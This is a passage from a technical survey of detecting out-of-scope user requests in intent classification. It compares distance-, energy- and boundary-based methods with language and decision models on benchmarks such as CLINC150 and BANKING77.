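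Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of the training data, so unfamiliar inputs should have higher energy. However, the training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not directly fix the level of the logits. Energy also shares a weakness with softmax, because the doubled vector described above has an energy of about −8 and is scored as even more familiar than the original. A request with the logits 5, 5 and 0 has a top probability of only 0.50 but an energy of −5.70. An energy threshold would accept it more readily than request A, although the classifier gives two intents equal probability.

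Ouyang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-based Unknown Intent Detection with Data Manipulation*, used energy to detect unknown intents. On CLINC150 and SNIPS, energy alone did about as well as strong existing methods, without the large gain seen on images. They then trained the classifier on generated OOD requests to widen the energy gap between known and OOD requests. Their method finds a word that carries the intent, such as "spend" in "How much did I spend this week", and replaces it with a word that fits the sentence but is unlikely under the known intents, such as "lose". It gives less weight to generated requests that seem to harm the classifier. Further training penalises known requests whose energy is above one limit and generated requests whose energy is below another. This improved detection but made it depend on how well the generated requests represent what users will ask.

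### Distance from the known intents

Instead of using the logits, a system can measure how far a request's vector lies from the training examples. The Mahalanobis distance is a common choice, and *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) used it to detect OOD inputs in neural networks. Podolskiy and colleagues' version for intents is

d(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

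Here μ_c is the average vector of the training requests for intent c, and Σ describes how far training vectors typically spread in each direction around their own intent's average. The system flags the request if d(x) is at or above a threshold.

Dividing by the spread matters when vectors vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose two requests each lie 2 units from an intent's average, one along an axis with variance 4 and the other along an axis with variance 0.25. Dividing the squared distance by the variance gives 2²/4 = 1 for the first request and 2²/0.25 = 16 for the second, so the second is much more unusual even though both are equally far from the average.

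On CLINC150, the Mahalanobis rule gave RoBERTa an AUROC of 98.4%, compared with 97.1% for the top probability. At 95% OOD recall, the false rejection rate fell from 11.6% to 6.8%. The advantage depends on the encoder, and with a convolutional network, an older and smaller kind of text model, the Mahalanobis rule did worse than the top probability on SNIPS (87.1% against 93.7%). Podolskiy and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's success to how it arranges the vectors after fine-tuning, when each intent's requests lay close together and the average vectors of different intents pointed in almost unrelated directions.

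The formula assumes that each intent has one cluster and that all the clusters have the same shape. Estimating Σ also takes a lot of data. Ten intents with five examples each give only 50 vectors of 768 numbers, which is far too few. The estimated Σ then has no inverse unless the designer simplifies or adjusts it.

A system that separates known from new requests well on average can still make mistakes when the two are closely related. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the system assigned that intent to a request to read a friend's message.

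### Nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour rule compares a request with individual training examples, so it makes no assumption about the shape of a cluster. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales each vector to length 1, sorts the training vectors by their distance from the new one and uses the distance to the k-th closest:

r_k = ‖z − z_(k)‖

The system flags the input if r_k is above a threshold. It has to store the training vectors, but according to the paper, modern methods can search billions of them in milliseconds.

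A single distance threshold for all intents works poorly if users phrase one intent in many ways and another in only a few, because a distance that is normal for the first may be unusual for the second. Choosing k is also difficult when data are scarce. With five examples per intent, the six nearest neighbours must include at least one from another intent. A related score, the local outlier factor, addresses the first problem by comparing the density of examples around a request with the density around its neighbours.

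Results for neighbour-based methods vary a great deal between studies. One such method, KNNCL, trains the encoder with nearest neighbours and then applies the local outlier factor. On StackOverflow, a set of programming questions sorted into 20 topics, Zou, Zhang and colleagues measured its overall accuracy at 83.3% with a quarter of the topics known (*Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification*, 2025). Xu, Kang and Lü list 28.7% for the same method, dataset and proportion (*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*, 2026). A gap this large more likely comes from settings or software than from chance, so a single published score for a neighbour-based method deserves little trust.

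### A learned boundary around each intent

A designer can avoid choosing one global threshold by drawing a boundary around each intent. Zhang, Xu and Lin do this with adaptive decision boundaries (ADB). Each intent k has a ball centred on c_k, the average of its training vectors, with a learned radius Δ_k. The system flags a request as new if it lies outside every ball, and otherwise assigns it to the intent with the nearest centre.

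A wide ball lets in OOD requests, and a tight one shuts out known requests. ADB handles this by minimising the average gap between the radius and each training example's distance from its centre:

loss = average of |‖z_i − c_k‖ − Δ_k|

During training, each example outside the ball increases the radius, and each one inside decreases it by the same amount. The loss is therefore smallest when the radius equals the median distance from the centre, which leaves half of the intent's training examples outside. That boundary would reject far too many known requests to produce the published scores, so training presumably stops well before reaching it.

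Zou and colleagues tested how much the radius matters on CLINC150. They set it by hand so that each ball enclosed a fixed share of its intent's training examples. The table gives macro-F1.

| Boundary | 25% of intents known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball around 80% of examples | 72.3 | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| Ball around 97.5% of examples | 83.2 | 85.1 | 87.0 |
| Ball around all examples | 80.1 | 86.6 | 89.3 |
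| Learned ellipsoid | 84.5 | 88.6 | 90.2 |

The best radius depends on how common OOD requests are in the test. Leaving out the most distant examples improves results when only a quarter of the intents are known, but not when three quarters are. A designer who does not know the OOD share of real traffic therefore cannot determine the right radius from a benchmark.

The ellipsoid in the last row is Zou and colleagues' own method, EliDecide. A ball has the same width in every direction, while an ellipsoid can be long in one direction and narrow in another. It accepts a request if

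‖A_k(z − c_k)‖ ≤ Δ_k

where A_k is a learned matrix that stretches and rotates the space, and Δ_k is the average distance of the intent's examples from their centre. During training, known examples outside the ellipsoid push it outwards. Artificial OOD examples, each a mixture of three requests with different intents, push it inwards even when they lie just outside. This second force is essential. When Zou and colleagues replaced it with ADB's inward pull, which uses only the intent's own examples, macro-F1 fell to 37.4, 59.2 and 74.2 in the three settings.

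The change of shape matters less, since the ellipsoid beat the best ball in each column by only 0.9 to 1.9 points. A ball around all the examples, with no boundary training, also beat the paper's rerun of ADB in every setting, although it used vectors from a better-trained encoder.

### Tighter clusters through contrastive training

All distance and boundary rules work better when requests with the same intent lie close together and different intents lie far apart. Ordinary fine-tuning does not aim at this, because it only has to give the correct intent a high probability. Supervised contrastive training works on the distances between requests directly. In Zeng, He and colleagues (2021), *Modeling Discriminative Representations for Out-of-Domain Detection with Supervised Contrastive Learning*, the loss for request i is

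loss_i = − average over j of log [ exp(s_i · s_j / τ) / sum over k ≠ i of exp(s_i · s_k / τ) ]

The vector s_i represents the request, and the product s_i · s_j measures how similar two vectors are. The average runs over the other requests j in the batch that have the same intent, and the sum runs over all other requests k in the batch. The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

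Suppose the batch contains one other request with the same intent, at a similarity of 0.8, and one with a different intent, at 0.6. With τ = 0.1, the loss is 0.127. If training lowers the second similarity to 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.002, and further separation changes it very little. *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (2021) points out this flattening and also tries a loss with a fixed margin between classes.

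Zeng and colleagues first trained encoders with the contrastive loss and then fine-tuned them in the usual way. With BERT on CLINC150, the average spread within an intent fell by about a fifth, OOD recall rose from 64.2% to 66.8%, and known-intent accuracy rose slightly. The gain was larger when training data were scarce. With a tenth of the known training requests, the OOD F1 of an older type of network rose from 42.2% to 50.1%.

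Later evidence also points to a modest benefit from contrastive training. Removing it from EliDecide lowered macro-F1 on CLINC150 by 0.5 to 1.3 points. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues tried two contrastive methods with only a few examples per intent and saw no promising improvement in detecting either near or far OOD requests. Contrastive training clusters requests by known intent but uses no OOD requests, so a request for an unsupported service may still land in the middle of a tight cluster if it resembles that cluster's intent.

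### Why near-OOD requests get through

Every rule above flags requests that do not resemble the known intents closely enough, but near-OOD requests do resemble them. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues compared the top probabilities that five pretrained models gave to different kinds of request. Far-OOD requests mostly had low probabilities, but near-OOD requests had probabilities that were close to those of known requests or overlapped with them, and no threshold can separate groups whose scores overlap.

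The cost was clear in their version of BANKING77 with 27 hidden intents. They trained RoBERTa on five examples per known intent and tuned the threshold separately for each kind of OOD request:

| OOD requests in the test | Known-intent accuracy | OOD recall | OOD precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far-OOD | 62.1% | 93.9% | 68.7% |
| Near-OOD | 43.0% | 83.1% | 46.3% |

The classifier caught 83% of near-OOD requests, but only by rejecting so many known requests that its accuracy on known intents was below 50%. With ten examples per intent, known-intent accuracy on the near-OOD test rose to 59.7%, but recall of near-OOD requests fell to 79.1%.

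More data did not remove the overlap either. When RoBERTa trained on all the examples from CLINC150's banking domain, it became more confident on near-OOD requests. The errors were concentrated in particular pairs of intents, such as the hidden bill-due intent and the known bill-balance intent.

Shared words such as "bill" and "pay" are probably not the main reason that a model confuses two intents. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues hid the five words that each confusing pair of intents shared most often, and the model still confused most of the pairs. One request about the due date of a water bill kept little more than "what day" and "my water", yet the model assigned it to the bill-balance intent with a probability of 0.84. However, a sentence full of gaps is itself unlike anything in the training data, so some of the model's confidence may come from the gaps.

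### Recent results

Sorting known requests is now nearly solved on these datasets. *DeepOpen* (Song, Naseem and Yuan, 2026) combined four classifiers and correctly labelled 98.0% of CLINC150's known test requests, and a single classifier reached 94.1% on BANKING77. Neither test contained any OOD requests. Most recent progress on detecting OOD requests has come from better vectors and from combining the rules above.

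Xu and colleagues separate detection from classification. A small sentence encoder called MiniLM, with 22 million parameters, produces the vectors, and they use it without further training. They reason that people phrase the same intent in several ways, so they split each intent's training requests into two clusters and give each cluster its own centre c and radius:

r = μ + λσ

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the distances within the cluster. The distance d is a simplified Mahalanobis distance that takes each of the vector's 384 numbers separately, which avoids estimating a large matrix. A request's score is the smallest value of d/r over all clusters, and the system flags it if the score is above 1. Two further steps, which use a language model with 135 million parameters, choose a domain and then an intent for the accepted requests. The boundary width λ is 0.5 for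 CLINC150 and 1 for the other datasets, and Xu and colleagues used some OOD examples to set it.

Rashwan and colleagues built DROID from two encoders, a general-purpose sentence encoder and one trained on unlabelled text to produce similar vectors for a sentence and a copy of it with words missing. Both stay fixed while a head with about 1.5 million parameters learns to combine their vectors. The head has one class for each known intent and one for OOD requests. It trains on two kinds of artificial OOD example, with 500 mixtures of known requests and 500 general-knowledge questions in each pass through the data. At test time, DROID flags a request as OOD unless one known intent has a probability of at least 0.7.

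The table gives F1 for known intents, followed by OOD F1. DA-ADB is Zhang, Xu and colleagues' improved version of ADB.

| Method | CLINC150, 25% known | CLINC150, 75% known | BANKING77, 25% known | BANKING77, 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 51.0 / 59.3 | 83.7 / 63.9 | 50.5 / 39.4 | 85.0 / 46.1 |
| DA-ADB | 79.6 / 93.2 | 88.4 / 86.0 | 73.1 / 86.6 | 85.9 / 69.4 |
| Multi-cluster | 71.8 / 95.0 | 66.3 / 87.1 | 75.8 / 94.0 | 70.3 / 86.5 |
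| DROID | 94.0 / 98.6 | 93.2 / 92.5 | 85.0 / 96.6 | 89.1 / 91.2 |

The multi-cluster method has a higher OOD F1 than DA-ADB throughout, but its known-intent F1 is lower in three of the four columns, by as much as 22 points. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the small models that label accepted requests, and suggest using a stronger classifier. That would help with wrong labels but could not recover known requests that the boundary has rejected. Their ablations remove the boundary step and exchange the models but do not compare two clusters per intent with one, so it is unclear how much the extra cluster contributes.

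DROID leads in every column, but its test sets probably inflate its scores. Rashwan and colleagues add CLINC150's 1,200 OOD requests to every test set, including BANKING77's. When 75% of BANKING77's intents are known, these far-OOD requests make up about 60% of all OOD requests, so the 91.2% largely reflects how well DROID detects far-OOD requests. When 25% are known, flagging every request as OOD would give an OOD F1 of about 90%.

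The comparison with older methods is also doubtful. The two papers report the same scores for most of the older methods, to two decimal places, even though they split the data differently, so at least one compares its own method with scores from a different split.

DROID also had help from outside data. Rashwan and colleagues state that they set the threshold using known requests only, but their validation set also contained 221 general-knowledge questions as OOD examples. More importantly, the second encoder had been adapted to text from CLINC150. With 25% of BANKING77's intents known, replacing it with an unadapted version cut known-intent F1 from 90.8% to 65.6% and OOD F1 from 95.6% to 89.8%. If the adaptation text included requests with the hidden intents, DROID had an advantage over the older methods on CLINC150. Still, a company with plenty of unlabelled customer messages could realistically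 adapt an encoder this way, and doing so seems to help more than the choice of rejection rule.

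## How often do language models accept requests they should reject?

A trained classifier flags a request when a score crosses a threshold that the designer chose, whereas a language model usually picks from a list of answers that includes "none of these". A false acceptance happens when the model picks a listed intent for an OOD request. Models from 2023 falsely accepted most OOD requests. Some 2026 models catch more than 80% of them, while others that classify known requests just as well catch fewer than a third.

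### Three ways to ask

The simplest method lists the supported intents in the prompt. Wang and colleagues told the model that it was an out-of-domain intent detector, gave it the intent names, and asked for either the matching name or "unknown". They also specified the answer format ("Intent: XX") so that software could read it. But because the model generated free text, it could still give an answer that was not on the list.

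That freedom explains the invented labels, which made up about 8.5% of GPT-3.5's answers when Wang and colleagues gave it all of CLINC150's intents. For a question about the number of primes between 0 and 100, it returned "math", which was not on the list. Newer models still invent labels. ATIS, a set of air travel requests, includes compound intents such as flight plus airfare, and Rodrigues and Vas found that Claude Haiku 4.5 often returned plausible combinations that are not in the dataset, even though their prompt specified an output format.

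A second method uses tool calling. Many language models can accept a list of software functions, or tools, and return the name of the one to run. In their zero-shot runs, Sali and Toraman left every tool's description empty, so the model saw only the intent names and the "fallback" tool. They also required a tool call, which prevented the model from inventing labels. But a model that would have answered "math" now has to choose between the fallback and a listed intent. If it picks a listed intent, it falsely accepts the request, and software can't catch that error as it could have caught an invalid label.

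The third method is to ask a decision model. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) describe Jev, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe AI, in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. A request to Jev has a "state", such as the customer's words, and one or more typed questions about it. A "Choice" question has up to 255 options, each with a name and an optional description. Jev returns its selection, a probability for every option and a confidence value. For CLINC150, Deußer and colleagues gave Jev 151 options, one for each of the 150 intents and one for out-of-scope requests. Without the out-of-scope option, Jev would have had to divide all its probability among the known intents, as an ordinary classifier does.

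According to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a request can mark one option as "none of these", or list that option like any other and rely on the model to recognise it from its description. The paper's models were trained with one fixed description of the option in each data source, and the paper lists the lack of training on other wordings as a limitation.

An ordinary language model can answer in the same format. Deußer and colleagues gave each option a short code, such as A or AA, and read the probability that each of two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, would output each code next. Decision models therefore differ from language models partly in their training and partly in how the software reads their answers.

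### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, the names of 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents in BANKING77 and CLINC150. They hid the other intents and gave it no example requests. For comparison, they trained UniNL on the datasets' training requests for the known intents. UniNL is a classifier that uses nearest neighbours both to train its encoder and to score how unusual a request is. The table gives percentages.

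| Dataset, intents known | GPT-3.5 OOD recall | GPT-3.5 OOD F1 | GPT-3.5 OOD precision (derived) | UniNL OOD recall | GPT-3.5 known-intent accuracy | UniNL known-intent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77, 25% | 39.1 | 55.2 | about 94 | 93.0 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| BANKING77, 50% | 22.2 | 33.8 | about 70 | 78.2 | 71.3 | 84.7 |
| BANKING77, 75% | 15.6 | 22.0 | about 37 | 85.7 | 62.9 | 81.8 |
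| CLINC150, 25% | 58.2 | 71.8 | about 94 | 77.3 | 81.3 | 97.3 |
| CLINC150, 50% | 37.3 | 51.4 | about 83 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| CLINC150, 75% | 33.2 | 41.7 | about 56 | 84.0 | 74.8 | 93.8 |

GPT-3.5 did worse than UniNL at both classifying known intents and detecting unseen ones, but on BANKING77 the gap was much larger for unseen intents. With half of that dataset's intents known, GPT-3.5 scored 13 points lower in known-intent accuracy and 56 points lower in OOD recall.

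Wang and colleagues do not report OOD precision (P), but rearranging the F1 formula gives it from F1 and recall (r):

P = F1 × r / (2r − F1)

With a quarter of BANKING77's intents known, this gives 0.552 × 0.391 / (0.782 − 0.552), or about 94%. The result is approximate because the formula is exact only for a single run, and the published scores are averages over three runs.

GPT-3.5 seldom answered "unknown" in that setting, but it was usually right when it did. This is less impressive than it sounds, because about 75% of the test requests were OOD, so flagging requests at random would have given a precision of about 75%. GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 910 of the 2,320 OOD requests and 60 of the 760 known ones. With three quarters of the intents known, it flagged roughly 120 of 760 OOD requests and 200 of 2,320 known ones.

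The false rejection rate therefore stayed at about 8–10% in all three BANKING77 settings, and precision fell because OOD requests became rarer and GPT-3.5 caught fewer of them. In the last setting it flagged 16% of OOD requests and 9% of known ones. Under the AUROC formula for systems that return only a label, these rates give a score of 0.54, hardly better than chance.

Recall counts only OOD requests, so the changing mix of requests cannot explain its fall. But as the share of known intents rises, the model has to search a longer list, which probably includes more intents similar to each hidden one.

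Wang and colleagues also compared six models. They apparently used a test with 20 known and 20 hidden intents, because GPT-3.5's scores match the ones they report for that test.

| Model | Known-intent accuracy | OOD recall | OOD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 73.6% | 34.4% | 48.5% |
| text-davinci-003 | 79.0% | 30.8% | 44.0% |
| Claude (2023) | 70.7% | 43.6% | 53.1% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 67.0% | 44.0% | 57.0% |
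| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 48.5% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4 | 87.5% | 49.5% | 63.3% |

GPT-4 correctly labelled 13 percentage points more of the known requests than GPT-3.5 but caught only one point more of the OOD requests. Of the two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 was better than its predecessor on known intents but worse on unseen ones. Better understanding of the listed intents did not by itself make these models better at detecting requests that fit none of them.

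### Claude and Mistral models on shoppers' questions

In 2024, Arora and colleagues tested seven models from Anthropic and Mistral on six datasets. Three were the HINT3 sets of first messages to live chatbots. The other three, ALC, ADP and OADP, were internal shopping datasets. ALC and ADP contain queries to a deployed shopping assistant and have 8 and 13 intents, respectively. OADP has the same intents as ADP, but its queries come from a question-and-answer forum.

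These models had much more help than GPT-3.5 did. Each prompt described every intent, asked the model to reason before answering, and included the example requests most similar to the new one, so the results are not zero-shot. Arora and colleagues also trained SetFit, which fine-tunes a sentence encoder on pairs of example requests, and a second version that also learned from artificial OOD requests. They made these requests by deleting or scrambling keywords, so that "looking for a gaming laptop" might become "looking for a". The table gives OOD recall as a percentage, with the models in order of their average.

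| Model | SOFMattress | Curekart | Powerplay11 | ALC | ADP | OADP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant v1 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 12.2 | 74.2 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 24.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.5 | 37.6 | 20.5 | 78.1 | 15.4 | 1.8 | 33.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.2 | 39.1 | 45.5 | 91.4 | 26.4 | 3.6 | 40.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 47.9 | 43.6 | 40.2 | 95.3 | 44.0 | 3.6 | 45.8 |
| Claude 2 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 58.0 | 94.5 | 33.0 | 23.2 | 57.9 |
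| Claude 3 Haiku | 73.6 | 71.6 | 56.1 | 96.1 | 59.3 | 3.6 | 60.1 |
| Mistral Large | 64.6 | 77.1 | 60.2 | 94.5 | 61.5 | 26.8 | 64.1 |
| SetFit | 56.3 | 29.3 | 79.8 | 59.4 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 37.8 |
| SetFit with artificial OOD requests | 68.1 | 59.2 | 66.5 | 84.4 | 15.4 | 0.0 | 48.9 |

The best model still accepted more than a third of the OOD requests on average. The dataset mattered at least as much as the model. Claude 3 Haiku caught 96% of the OOD requests in ALC but 4% of those in OADP. OADP has only 56 OOD requests, of which Claude 3 Haiku caught two and Mistral Large caught 15 (27%). The exact figures are unreliable with so few requests, but every model did far worse on OADP than on the other datasets.

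Claude 3 Sonnet is larger than Claude 3 Haiku, but it caught fewer OOD requests on five of the six datasets and the same number on the sixth. Sonnet still had the higher overall F1 on ALC, ADP and OADP, so a designer who chose between them by overall F1 on those datasets would have picked the model that accepted more OOD requests.

Arora and colleagues also report how well one model, Mistral 7B, handled known requests in the HINT3 sets. It labelled 84%, 86% and 69% of them correctly on SOFMattress, Curekart and Powerplay11, but caught 47%, 38% and 21% of the OOD requests. The trained classifiers were inconsistent. Plain SetFit had the highest recall on Powerplay11 but missed almost every OOD request in ADP.

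These figures cannot be compared directly with those for GPT-3.5 because the models, prompts and data all differ. HINT3 also counts mixed-language messages as OOD, which probably makes the models' recall look somewhat lower than it should.

### GPT-4o and its contemporaries

Sali and Toraman used a design closer to Wang and colleagues'. They hid half of the intents in each of six datasets and asked the model to choose a tool from the names alone. The datasets were BANKING77, CLINC150, DSTC Finance (finance requests from a research competition), and three in-house sets from real banking, insurance and telecommunications applications. They compared GPT-4o with a simple trained classifier that flagged any request whose top probability was below 0.9. They also ran two more language models on three of the datasets. The table gives zero-shot OOD recall as a percentage.

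| Dataset | Trained classifier | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 42.5 | 66.0 | – | – |
| CLINC150 | 56.0 | 82.9 | 54.8 | 55.5 |
| DSTC Finance | 78.5 | 92.3 | 52.2 | 73.1 |
| In-house banking | 81.7 | 84.9 | – | – |
| In-house insurance | 85.6 | 80.7 | 48.9 | 45.6 |
| In-house telecommunications | 86.3 | 81.2 | – | – |

GPT-4o's figures come from its comparison with the trained classifier. In a separate set of runs with the other two language models, it scored 81.3% on CLINC150, 93.6% on DSTC Finance and 79.5% on insurance. Each figure is an average of three runs, so a gap of one or two points between models means little.

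GPT-4o rejected far more OOD requests than its contemporaries, and the models differed mostly on those requests. In the separate runs on the insurance data, Llama 3.1 had a slightly higher macro-F1 on known intents than GPT-4o (79.3% against 78.5%) but accepted 54% of the OOD requests, compared with 21% for GPT-4o.

With half of BANKING77's intents known, OOD F1 was 71.6%, up from 33.8% for GPT-3.5. Sali and Toraman take this as evidence of rapid progress, but note that the prompts and the choice of hidden intents differed. They also tested at most ten requests per intent and forced a tool call where Wang and colleagues accepted free text. These differences probably explain some of the 38-point gap, but seem unlikely to explain all of it.

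GPT-4o also flagged more requests in general. Its scores on BANKING77 imply an OOD precision of about 78% and a false rejection rate of about 18%, nearly twice that of GPT-3.5. It also separated OOD requests from in-scope ones better, which flagging more requests would not achieve by itself. Its AUROC, again from the formula for label-only systems, was about 0.74, compared with 0.56 for GPT-3.5.

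Whether GPT-4o beat trained classifiers depends on the classifier. The one in the table is deliberately basic, with a frozen encoder and a threshold that Sali and Toraman fixed at 0.9. UniNL, which Wang and colleagues trained on full data, had an OOD F1 of 81.2% on BANKING77 and 85.8% on CLINC150 with half of the intents known. GPT-4o, given no examples and tested on different splits, reached 71.6% and 84.5%. It therefore trailed UniNL on the narrow dataset, BANKING77, and roughly matched it on the broad one, CLINC150.

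The basic classifier caught slightly more OOD requests than GPT-4o on the insurance and telecommunications data, where it had only about five training examples per intent. But it also raised more false alarms. Its OOD precision on the telecommunications data was about 73%, compared with about 90% for GPT-4o.

Sali and Toraman attribute the weak results on BANKING77 to misleading labels and overlapping intents. Some of GPT-4o's false acceptances there may be answers a bank employee would also have given.

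### CLINC150 in 2026

Two newer studies use CLINC150's own OOD requests and keep all 150 intents on the list. The next table compares them with the two earlier tests. The last column gives the share of known requests that the model flagged as OOD, calculated from each study's published scores.

| Model | Known intents listed | Source of OOD requests | OOD recall | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
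| GPT-3.5 | 75 | Hidden intents | 37.3% | about 8% |
| GPT-4o | 75 | Hidden intents | 82.9% | about 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 150 | Separately collected | 85.6% | about 3.5% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 150 | Separately collected | 58.1% | about 0.2% |
| Jev | 150 | Separately collected | 77.6% | about 1% |

The first two rows test hidden intents, which are usually closer to the listed intents than the separately collected requests in the last three rows are. The lower false rejection rates in the last three rows could therefore come from better models, easier requests or both.

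Rodrigues and Vas measured Claude Haiku 4.5 and RoBERTa on the same 5,500 requests, so those two rows are directly comparable. They conclude that language models are much better at recognising requests outside the list. Claude Haiku's recall was 27 points higher, but it also wrongly flagged about 158 of 4,500 known requests, compared with about 11 for RoBERTa. Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa with an extra class for OOD requests, which gives a designer no threshold to lower. With the threshold rules that Podolskiy and colleagues tested, RoBERTa caught 95% of CLINC150's OOD requests but wrongly flagged 7–12% of known ones. The 27-point gap therefore overstates Claude Haiku's advantage over a trained model tuned to catch OOD requests. Claude Haiku is still more convenient, since it needed no training data.

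Deußer and colleagues found that Jev labelled 92.1% of CLINC150's known requests correctly and that 94.1% of the requests it flagged were OOD. Like many of the older models, it was usually right when it flagged a request but flagged too few OOD requests. Only 18% of the test requests were OOD, however, so relative to the share of OOD requests, its flags were right much more often than GPT-3.5's.

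Contamination may have inflated every recent model's score on CLINC150. Deußer and colleagues say they cannot rule it out for Jev, because TypeSafe AI has not published the training data.

### Contact-centre requests with short lists

Results were less favourable in a test on private data. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) compared nine decision models with 13 language models on tasks from Dialpad, a company that sells software for contact centres. In the intent task, each model received a customer's request with 4 to 21 options and their descriptions, but no examples. Of the 762 requests, 618 matched one of the configured intents and 144 matched none, for which the right answer was "no intent". The requests in this task are synthetic, which the paper lists as a limitation.

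In a second task, each model received a customer conversation and three knowledge base articles, and had to choose the article that answered the customer's question or state that none did. A relevant article existed for 305 of the 485 conversations. Like intent detection with unseen intents, this task requires the model to decide between the listed options and "none of these". The table shows the results for both tasks as percentages, with the models ordered by their recall of "no intent".

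| Model | Type | Accuracy on known intents | Recall of "no intent" | Accuracy when an article is relevant | Recall of "none relevant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Decision-1 | Decision | 83.3 | 86.8 | 78.7 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language | 86.4 | 84.7 | 77.7 | 73.9 |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | Language | 86.4 | 81.3 | 80.3 | 76.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language | 87.5 | 56.9 | 83.0 | 47.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Language | 89.8 | 41.7 | 84.3 | 27.8 |
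| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Language | 90.3 | 36.1 | 79.0 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Language | 88.7 | 34.7 | 81.0 | 30.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language | 90.5 | 29.2 | 77.7 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Language | 91.4 | 29.2 | 83.0 | 62.8 |
| OpenJev | Decision | 92.2 | 27.1 | 86.2 | 48.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 89.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B | Language | 87.7 | 22.9 | 75.1 | 54.4 |
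| Jev | Decision | 92.1 | 21.5 | 82.0 | 45.0 |
| Kev | Decision | 80.7 | 20.1 | 77.0 | 35.6 |
| Clef | Decision | 89.8 | 18.1 | 83.9 | 25.6 |
| lev | Decision | 85.0 | 17.4 | 78.7 | 32.2 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Language | 85.6 | 11.1 | 74.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenJev-Flash | Decision | 88.2 | 9.7 | 84.3 | 33.9 |
| Clef-Flash | Decision | 86.4 | 6.3 | 77.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Language | 80.1 | 4.9 | 59.3 | 3.3 |
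| Gemma-4-E2B | Language | 85.3 | 4.2 | 74.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | Language | 77.3 | 0.7 | 63.0 | 0.6 |

Only four of the 22 models caught more than half of the 144 out-of-distribution (OOD) requests, and 15 caught fewer than 30%. Yet 21 of the 22 correctly labelled between 80% and 92% of the requests with known intents. Qwen-3.5-2B, the smallest model in the study, caught one OOD request. The top three models caught 125, 122 and 117. With so few OOD requests, their order is uncertain, but the gap between them and the rest is far too large to be due to chance.

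OpenJev and Jev were the most accurate on known requests, at about 92%. The three best detectors of OOD requests were less accurate on known ones, with 86.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen-3.8-27B and 83.3% for Gemini-Decision-1. Which model a designer should prefer depends on how common OOD requests are. If every error counts equally, Gemini 3.8 Flash is more accurate overall than OpenJev only when more than about 9% of requests are OOD. A designer who thinks a false acceptance does more harm than a false rejection would prefer Gemini 3.8 Flash at a smaller share of OOD requests.

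Most decision models abstained less than the better language models, but the interface alone does not explain this. Gemini-Decision-1 had the highest recall of any model. GPT-6 Luna Decisions, which appears to be GPT-6 Luna behind a decision interface, caught 25.0% of the requests that matched no intent, compared with 56.9% for the language model. In the document task, the decision version scored higher than the language model, at 60.0% compared with 47.8%.

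The document results also show that models can fail this way when the list is short. With only three articles to rule out, GPT-5.6 Luna chose an irrelevant one in 72% of the conversations where none was relevant. Gemma-4-E2B did so every time. Qwen-3.8-27B, which did best, chose an irrelevant article in 23% of these conversations.

The same model can get very different results on CLINC150. Jev 1.13 labelled 92.1% of known requests correctly in studies by Deußer and colleagues and by Laskar and colleagues, but it caught 77.6% of the OOD requests in the first study and 21.5% in the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 85.6% of CLINC150's OOD requests, while its successor, Claude Haiku 5.5, caught 29.2% of Dialpad's. The newer version is unlikely to have become so much worse at the task.

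One possible reason is that the synthetic requests without an intent resemble the listed intents more closely than CLINC150's scattered topics do, which would make the Dialpad test mostly near-OOD. Jev or Claude may also have learned from CLINC150, or the "none of these" option may have been worded less effectively in one study than in the other. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* points out that most studies of decision models write their own prompts and option texts, so a difference between two studies' results can't be attributed to the model alone. Only a test that changed one factor at a time could separate these explanations. Until then, high recall on CLINC150 is weak evidence that a model will notice unsupported requests in a particular company's traffic.

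### The largest models

Laskar and colleagues tested small open models and inexpensive commercial ones. They used two stronger models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, only as reference judges for a separate task. Rodrigues and Vas tested a single language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and acknowledge that larger ones would change the results. A very large model might therefore do better at intent detection than any model in these tables.

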